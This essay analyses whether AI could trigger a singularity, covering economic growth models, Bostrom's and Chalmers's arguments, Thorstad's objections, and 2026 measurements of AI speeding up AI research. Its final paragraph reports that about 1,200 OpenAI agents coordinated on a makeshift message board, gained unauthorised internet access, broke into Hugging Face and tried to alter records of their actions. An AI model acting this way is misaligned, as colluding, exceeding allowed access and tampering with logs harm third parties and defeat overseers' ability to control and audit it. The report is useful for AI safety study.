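If people always have to do some of the essential work, there is no singularity. Jones and Tonetti give looking after a confused patient at night and running a kindergarten as examples of work that people may keep doing for decades. With 5% of tasks never automated and σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would eventually fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. Yet in the private business simulation, nobody could tell this future from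 the explosive one by its growth rate for the next 75 years.

In other recent models, automation can overcome the bottleneck. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines and people may complement each other at any given moment, but the economy keeps producing data that lets machines take over more tasks, and output becomes infinite in finite time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model of linked research fields in which a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. In GATE, which the research organisation Epoch AI published in 2025, spending on computers improves AI, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computers. Economists mostly agree on the theory and disagree mainly over how quickly AI would take over the tasks that are hardest to automate.

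### Hammond's critique

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond doubts that growth equations can settle the matter. He expects AI to speed up science greatly but can't imagine sustained growth of 30% a year.

He argued that the explosive result follows from a knife-edge condition. In the simplest models without technological progress, growth fades if the returns to machines and AI workers are even slightly below constant and runs to infinity if they are slightly above. This is true of those models, but Erdil and Besiroglu's condition is less delicate because better technology can make up for a shortfall in d. In their model, growth is constant only when d is exactly 0.68, and it accelerates at any higher value.

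Hammond has a better argument about the 0.32 itself, which describes human research over several decades. He expects the return to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. If it did, the acceleration would continue only if d were at least 1, so a small shortage of anything would stop it. Nobody has data on research efforts thousands of times larger than today's, so neither side has much evidence for its assumption.

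He also argued that returns can increase in one industry without increasing in the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it grows, but people tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and what the owner learned about pizza is of limited use for making hamburgers. Hammond sees people as a bottleneck as consumers too, since even the richest have only 24 hours in a day. This limit makes it doubtful that the extra output would improve anyone's life in proportion. It is a weaker reason to expect measured output to stop growing, because GDP also counts new machines, laboratories and power stations.

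He takes little reassurance from China's 10% growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu cite as a precedent. He compares it to a car accelerating from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, which the driver would survive, although going from 60 to 600 in the same time would kill her.

Physical limits are a less immediate obstacle. Trammell and Korinek note that people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth's surface. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that about 1.5% of habitable land is built up, and conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold even if each unit of it needed as much land and energy as today. At 30% growth a year, output would increase that much in less than 18 years.

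They consider slow automation a more plausible obstacle. A ten-thousandfold rise in output spread over 80 years would mean growth of only about 12% a year. They doubt that automation would take so long, and they point out that the last tasks to be automated add the most to output. If machines took over 1% of tasks every year, growth would be slow for decades and very fast at the end.

### Forecasts and early signs

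Davidson wrote his report to check a colleague's estimate that AI would probably transform the economy before 2100. Besides citing the long historical acceleration and the models with AI workers, he argued that 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another increase, because growth has sped up greatly in the past for reasons that economists don't fully understand. He also listed objections: 30% growth is far outside anything on record, no part of the economy shows signs of explosive growth, and models that predict infinite output are hard to trust. He concluded that both explosive growth and stagnation were plausible.

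Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30%, given sufficiently advanced AI. They themselves gave about even odds that AI would automate most work and cause explosive growth by 2100. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy, Clancy objected that electricity, modern chemistry and computers had each transformed life without moving American growth far from 2%. Besiroglu answered that growth models predict a different result for a technology that can substitute for labour in general. Historical precedent is of limited use here because every earlier invention left most tasks to people.

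Forecasts for the near future have mostly been modest. As Jones and Tonetti report, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and estimated 0.7 points. After ten years, AI would have made the economy at most 1% larger by the first estimate and about 7% larger by the second.

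Opinions have not converged since. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects bottlenecks to delay the large gains. He observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones assumes. The post gives 13% for 2040 as Jones's fastest scenario, while the March version of his paper with Tonetti gives 9.6%, so the economists' estimates are still changing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

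In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus used existing data to test whether a singularity was approaching. In what he called a supply-side singularity, machines and information replace labour so well that growth no longer depends on people. He derived several signs that should appear beforehand, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to owners of capital. The data failed most of his tests, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

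Nordhaus's conclusion is now somewhat old, but one of the signs is easy to update. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's model predicts, though most of those years came before AI could do much office work. Faster growth would be a weaker signal, because building a data centre raises GDP as soon as construction starts, even if its computers never replace any workers.

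### Economic and technological singularities

Thorstad distinguishes an economic singularity from a technological one. In the forum discussion of his paper, a critic cited Erdil and Besiroglu to show that ordinary growth models lead to hyperbolic growth even though ideas get harder to find. Thorstad's side replied that the paper was about the technological singularity. They called the economic one a fringe topic that professional economists could discuss among themselves, and said that anyone who wanted to change those economists' minds should publish in leading economics journals.

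The critics didn't accept the separation. One said that Nordhaus had used "economic singularity" in the same sense as "technological singularity", and that economists regard innovation as the main cause of long-run growth. Another commenter sided with Thorstad, arguing that even if the economy grew ten times faster, AI that can do human jobs need not be intelligent enough to overpower people.

Explosive economic growth and a technological singularity are different events, even when they have the same cause. In the model with AI workers and fixed technology, output grows very quickly because the economy has more machines, although no machine gets more intelligent. A boom in GDP would therefore be poor evidence that a singularity had happened. In the model with bottlenecks, AI could become a thousand times better at mathematics and hardly affect output, because people would still be slow at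 other essential work. GDP would then be almost no use as a warning of a singularity.

Thorstad cites the increasing difficulty of research as a reason to doubt that growth in AI will keep accelerating. The economic models include that difficulty, with a value estimated from real research, and growth still accelerates if output can buy researchers. Diminishing returns therefore slow an explosion but are not enough by themselves to rule it out.

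The advice to defer to sceptical economists is also dated, because leading growth economists now study the possibility of a singularity themselves. Jones, who helped to develop the theory of bottlenecks, now publishes simulations that end in infinite income, though he remains sceptical about the speed.

### Whether tenfold growth would be a discontinuity

A rise in the growth rate from 3% to 30% a year could be either accelerated or accelerating growth. In Trammell and Korinek's economy with scarce land, the rate moves to a new level and stays there, so growth is accelerated. In the models with automated research, growth is accelerating, and the rate keeps rising past 30%. An observer who saw growth reach 30% couldn't tell immediately which was happening.

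The difference might not matter for some time to people living through it. World output is now about 110 times its 1820 level. At 30% growth a year, the same increase would take 18 years, roughly the time from starting school to leaving university. Hanson would count such a change as a singularity. The growth rate would rise by a smaller factor than he finds for farming and industry, but people would have far less time to adapt.

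Fast growth of this kind would not necessarily be a discontinuity in Thorstad's sense, which requires humanity's fate to depend on its dealings with artificial agents. Machines that produced almost everything might still do what their owners wanted. But such growth would bring society closer to depending on them in this way, because the labour share of income falls towards zero in most of these models. Workers have often influenced governments and employers by threatening to stop work, and that threat is weaker when machines can replace them.

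### An AI-run economy on the four tests

An AI-run economy passes the rate test only while its growth rate is rising. With AI workers and scarce land, the rate rises during the transition to a higher constant rate. With automated research and d above 0.68, it rises until the economy reaches some limit outside the model. If people keep a few essential tasks, growth speeds up and later slows down.

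The extent of growth varies just as widely. A hundredfold rise in output before land and energy become scarce would roughly match the growth in world output since 1820. In Jones and Tonetti's private business simulation, income per person only about triples between 2020 and 2075. The hundredfold rise is in output, so it can't be compared directly with the hundredfold to thousandfold rise in intelligence that Loosemore and Goertzel require.

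The growth of an economy automated by AI seems hard to foresee. In one paper, one simulation has growth at 2.5% in 2075 and another has income becoming infinite before 2060, and the difference comes mostly from how fast machines improve. Choosing between them today is about as hard as choosing between Condorcet and Malthus was in 1800. People can describe both futures, which Vinge's "opaque wall" would rule out, but they have little idea which to prepare for.

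Governments could control growth by creating bottlenecks on purpose. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of laws that keep AI out of courtrooms and hospitals unless people supervise it. If the supervised tasks were essential and nobody could evade the law, growth would stay finite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) finds that moving automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety, could also prevent an explosion. Moving a constant share of them only delays the singularity. But if the share rose with the AI's capability, to 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at a thousand times, growth would be merely exponential.

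Such rules would be harder to keep in place than to write. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain restricted the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but smugglers took both abroad. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because any country that relaxed its rules could gain enormous wealth and military power. Jones adds that bottlenecks may slow the benefits of AI without slowing the dangers. Prosperity requires every essential task to go well, but someone who wants to do harm may need AI to be superhuman at only one task, such as breaking into a bank's computers.

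## Self-improving AI: models and measurements

Models of an AI-run economy describe growth in output, but the singularity hypothesis concerns growth in machine intelligence, which Thorstad compares with population growth. Philosophers have worked out in theory how this growth might proceed. More recently, researchers have begun to measure how fast AI is improving and how much it contributes to its own improvement.

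### Good's argument and the speed explosion

I. J. Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task, including the design of machines. If people designed this machine, it could design a better one, and the next machine could do the same. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

An intelligence explosion would not follow if the improvements kept shrinking. If the first redesign raised intelligence by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, every machine would be better than the last, but the endless series would add only about 21% in total. An explosion therefore requires a further assumption about the size of each step.

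Chalmers's 2010 proportionality thesis holds that a designer's skill at building intelligent systems always rises at least in proportion to its own intelligence. A machine 10% more intelligent than its designer would build one at least 10% more intelligent than itself. At 10% per generation, intelligence rises a thousandfold after 73 generations. If each generation took a year, this would be 73 years of steady exponential growth.

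To support the thesis, Chalmers compared the computing pioneer Alan Turing with an average person. He considered the difference in their design abilities fairly small, yet Turing's work led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one example from the early days of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show that gains stay proportionate over many generations. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but much worse at designing such systems, so greater intelligence doesn't always bring greater design ability.

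A second argument makes each generation shorter than the last. In 1996, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once machines do the work and think twice as fast, the next two years of work take them one calendar year. The following doubling takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Chalmers combined the two arguments by supposing that each generation is both twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, which would produce infinitely many generations within four years. After ten generations, with a day and a half of the four years left, the machines would be about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The 73rd redesign, which completes the thousandfold rise in intelligence, would have to take about 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Light travels four thousandths of a millimetre in that time, so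 a signal could not cross a computer chip. Physical limits would therefore stop this explosion after a large gain in speed but only a modest gain in intelligence.

### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a simple relationship:

rate of change of intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence.

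Let I be the system's intelligence, and let the clock start when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone outside it. If we set both contributions to 1 at that point, outside effort stays at 1 and the system's own effort equals I. Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, so every gain makes the next one easier. With k for the overall pace,

dI/dt = k·(1 + I) / (1/I) = k·I·(1 + I)

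He chose the pace so that outside effort alone would double intelligence every 18 months. That makes k equal to ln 2 / 18, or about 0.0385 a month, where ln is the natural logarithm. Collecting the terms in I and integrating from I = 1 gives the time needed to reach any level:

t = (18 / ln 2) × ln(2I / (1 + I))

Intelligence doubles after 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.97 months. As I grows without limit, the fraction 2I / (1 + I) approaches 2, so t approaches 18 months. Intelligence therefore becomes infinite at 18 months, when outside effort alone would have doubled it once. These times match the figures Thorstad quotes from Bostrom.

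Most of this is due to the assumption about recalcitrance. The cases in the table have the same starting point and differ only in how recalcitrance responds to intelligence.

| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Intelligence after 18 months | Later growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | infinite | hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 3.0 | exponential |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | 2.1 | roughly linear |

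Bostrom based the top row on the history of computing, assuming that capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that effort was far from constant, since chip research had to grow 18-fold to keep Moore's law going. He also objects that intelligence does not rise in proportion to capacity.

The first objection is weaker than he suggests. Bostrom's recalcitrance is effort per unit, not per doubling. At one doubling every two years, chip capacity grew about three-millionfold between 1971 and 2014, so each added unit took far less effort at the end than at the start. If recalcitrance fell at the rate these figures imply, roughly as I^(−0.8), the model would still reach infinity, but after about 23 months instead of 18.

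The second objection is much more serious. If each doubling of capacity adds a fixed amount of intelligence, then intelligence grew only linearly over those decades while effort rose 18-fold. In that case recalcitrance also rose 18-fold, and the model produces no explosion. The dispute therefore depends on how intelligence relates to computing power.

Bostrom also described ways progress might become easier, such as training on much larger libraries or a single clever insight in software. Thorstad finds the first plausible but sees no reason to think it would make machines far more capable than people. He says the second only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

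### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues that exponential or faster growth lasting until machines exceed people as far as people exceed mice would be so unusual that advocates must do more than show it could happen. This is reasonable, but the burden of proof depends on the size of the claim. An advocate who expects AI research to run ten times faster for a year needs much less evidence than one who expects a thousandfold rise in intelligence.

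His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in medicine and farming. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and getting better at fishing doesn't add more fish. On his blog, he concluded that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, progress will steadily slow even when AI does all the research. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of his paper pointed out that this doesn't follow, because the amount of research done by AI might grow faster than the difficulty.

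Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate which grows faster. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They considered AI that does all of the research, with a fixed stock of computers:

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β)

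Here A is the quality of AI software and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. In three areas of AI research, the central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are much wider, and two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would slow down.

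With the average estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, AI progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months. If the doublings continued to shorten this way, software quality would become infinite after about 19 months, so the forecast relies on the equation close to the point where it breaks down.

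The value of λ is also suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, whereas *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the usual assumption that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so λ can't exceed 1. With λ at 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if r stayed the same, and progress would not accelerate at all if β stayed at 1.01. Chan and colleagues also warn that computing power grew rapidly during the period used for these estimates, which may have made software research look more productive than it was.

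Bottlenecks could limit AI research as they could limit an automated economy. If nine-tenths of the research process became instantaneous, the whole would be only ten times faster. AI research depends heavily on experiments that need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. According to Chan and colleagues, software alone probably can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must.

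Training time is another bottleneck, since a large run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of starting again. Advocates can also reply that even if progress could speed up only tenfold, a decade of it would fit into a year.

Physical limits, Thorstad's fourth reason, already affect computer chips. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, densely packed circuits overheat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. But AI developers can also write better software and buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has fallen about 700-fold since then. They also cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Both trends must eventually end, and some limits are close, since a program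 that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency.

Finally, Thorstad argues that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips increased about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be strange to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoirs in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains.

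Whether a gain is linear depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one. A program that gains 50 points every year therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad challenged advocates to find a performance measure that grows exponentially. One has appeared since his paper, though it has problems.

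### Counting researchers instead of intelligence

The best reply to several of these objections is to count research labour instead of measuring intelligence. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers if AI systems could do expert research at today's running costs. They divided the roughly 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) that OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a system would use to do one researcher's work for a day. They say the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

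Even the low end, 2 million, is hundreds of times the number of researchers at the leading companies. No single system would have to be more intelligent than a good human researcher. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound because the AI workers could also try to make themselves more intelligent.

This reply makes population a closer comparison than Thorstad's critics usually admit, because the number of workers is what grows. But a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a free computer, while a human researcher takes decades to raise and educate. Better software also lets the same machines run more copies.

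Having many researchers may not be enough, however. Twenty million average researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional researcher would, and many problems must be solved in a certain order, which limits how much work can be done in parallel. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a report by the economist Phil Trammell, which argues that this limit could delay a singularity even after machines have taken over research.

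### Whether measured progress is exponential or faster

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, called the system's "time horizon". Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. The table METR published with *Time Horizon 1.1* in January 2026 gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Doubling every seven months means growth of about 3.3-fold a year, and doubling every 89 days means about 17-fold.

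The shrinking figures look like accelerating growth, but a single increase in the growth rate could also produce them because the periods overlap. Suppose the horizon doubled every 200 days until the start of 2024 and every 90 days afterward. By the start of 2026, its average doubling time would be 148 days since 2019, 110 days since 2023 and 90 days since 2024.

If the growth rate kept rising, the long-run result would be very different. If the horizon keeps doubling every 89 days, it grows about a thousandfold in 890 days. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into the same 890 days. After the first year, however, the horizon would have grown 17-fold in the first case and 32-fold in the second, so a twofold error in measuring the latest models could hide the difference.

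METR's measurements are also unreliable above 16 hours with its current set of tasks, as METR warned in May 2026. They are therefore least reliable for the newest models, which would provide the best evidence of further acceleration.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, which Epoch found was nearly twice the earlier pace. The yearly gain has been fairly steady since then, so progress on this index does not appear to be accelerating further.

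Much of that gain comes from greater computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use figures in which tripling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 7 points to a model's score, and increasing training computing four- to fivefold adds 9 to 10. Efficiency and computing each grow by roughly these multiples every year, and the two gains together come close to the rise that Epoch observes. Steady progress on the index has therefore depended on companies spending more every year, and isn't by itself evidence that AI is improving AI.

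Neither scale can show how fast intelligence is growing. A population of 8 billion is twice as large as one of 4 billion, but a system that completes eight-hour tasks isn't obviously twice as intelligent as one that completes four-hour tasks, and nobody knows what would count as half as much intelligence. On the same data, intelligence has grown exponentially if it is proportional to the time horizon, but linearly if it is proportional to the logarithm of the time horizon.

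The rate test is therefore harder to apply to intelligence than to population or output, and advocates of the singularity hypothesis have not supplied the unit of intelligence it would require. Tests of AI systems can also miss much of what matters in practice. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

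### How strong the feedback was by mid-2026

A direct way to look for recursive self-improvement is to ask how much a better AI model speeds up the research behind the next one. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed. It requires that

return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

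They set the first term to 1 because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind them have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, so the middle term must be above 1/6.5. This means each extra point on Epoch's index has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual effect from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. Claude models improved by 16 points over about the same period, so the gain was 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, it would have been more than ninefold. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, although the effect seemed to be getting stronger.

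This conclusion is sensitive to the first term. One cited estimate has the efficiency of AI algorithms growing tenfold a year, not threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, below the observed 9%. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, because engineers were judging their own productivity and engineering is only part of research. The calculation is mainly useful for identifying what companies would have to measure.

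They also think any acceleration might be a temporary "growth spurt". AI is likely to be best at improving the parts of model training that are easy to check, and progress would slow again once the other parts became the bottleneck. The acceleration could also remain narrow, with AI improving rapidly at mathematics and programming but much more slowly at work where success is hard to judge.

By Anthropic's own figures, AI has taken over a growing share of the company's research without doubling the pace. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Yet the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September found no sustained twofold speed-up.

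These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The 26% is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR published stronger evidence of a speed-up on 5 November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR had access to confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's test results had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and it estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

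METR's range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). If we accept the central figures, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public report, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

In the same week, Anthropic wrote in a filing for a sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy, as quoted by Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold is AI research going twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

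A 1.9-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a larger speed-up in research itself. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, explains that AI helps with research work but doesn't directly provide more chips or data. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If algorithms normally contribute 7 of about 16 points a year and computing power contributes the rest, algorithmic progress would have to triple to make the total grow 1.9 times as fast.

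The speed-up hasn't yet appeared in Epoch's industry-wide index, which follows the best public model from any company. One company could therefore improve faster without changing the overall trend, and METR also saw models that the public had not. Before METR's study was published, Naam (2026) argued in the essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that flat results on OpenAI's real research tasks were evidence against an explosion. The industry trend and those results don't rule out faster progress inside Anthropic, but they are a reason not to assume that every company has sped up.

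Rodriguez describes test scores that began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. A single increase in the rate like this is accelerated growth. For the rate to keep rising, the faster progress would have to produce models that speed up research again and again. According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

That condition has some support, because METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. But according to CNA, METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. If AI can't take over those stages, research could level off at twice its old speed.

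### Self-improving AI on the four tests

The pace of AI progress rose across the industry around 2024 and again at Anthropic in late 2025, so it has passed the rate test at least twice in a short time. Two increases so close together are consistent with the early part of an accelerating curve. But world population growth also accelerated for centuries before its rate peaked, and the record for AI covers only a few years.

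The extent of the growth depends on what we count. The training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years. That is 2.8 factors of ten, about three times the figure for population growth since 1800. In Chan and colleagues' forecast, software quality rises by another 2.6 factors of ten by the time progress is ten times faster. But these are gains in efficiency, and nobody can say how large they are in terms of intelligence, so they can't be compared with Loosemore and Goertzel's minimum of two to three factors of ten.

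Experts have struggled to foresee even the next few years. In an August 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with better algorithms, would accelerate threefold by 2029. Forecasters with strong records put the chance at 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists in its references an update from that November by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Demographers in 1960 could at least describe a more crowded world, but people who expect AI to take over its own development offer no comparable agreed picture of life afterwards.

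People can still stop or slow the process, because it depends on large data centres and a few companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects it to go badly if machines fully take over AI research, but points out that the companies could stop, or others could stop them. Local opposition has already had some effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

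Control over the AI systems themselves is less secure. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on a security test, organised themselves on a makeshift message board. The agents gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much research AI is doing and to prepare ways of pausing it. They argue that these measures must be ready in advance because an explosion could move faster than normal policymaking.
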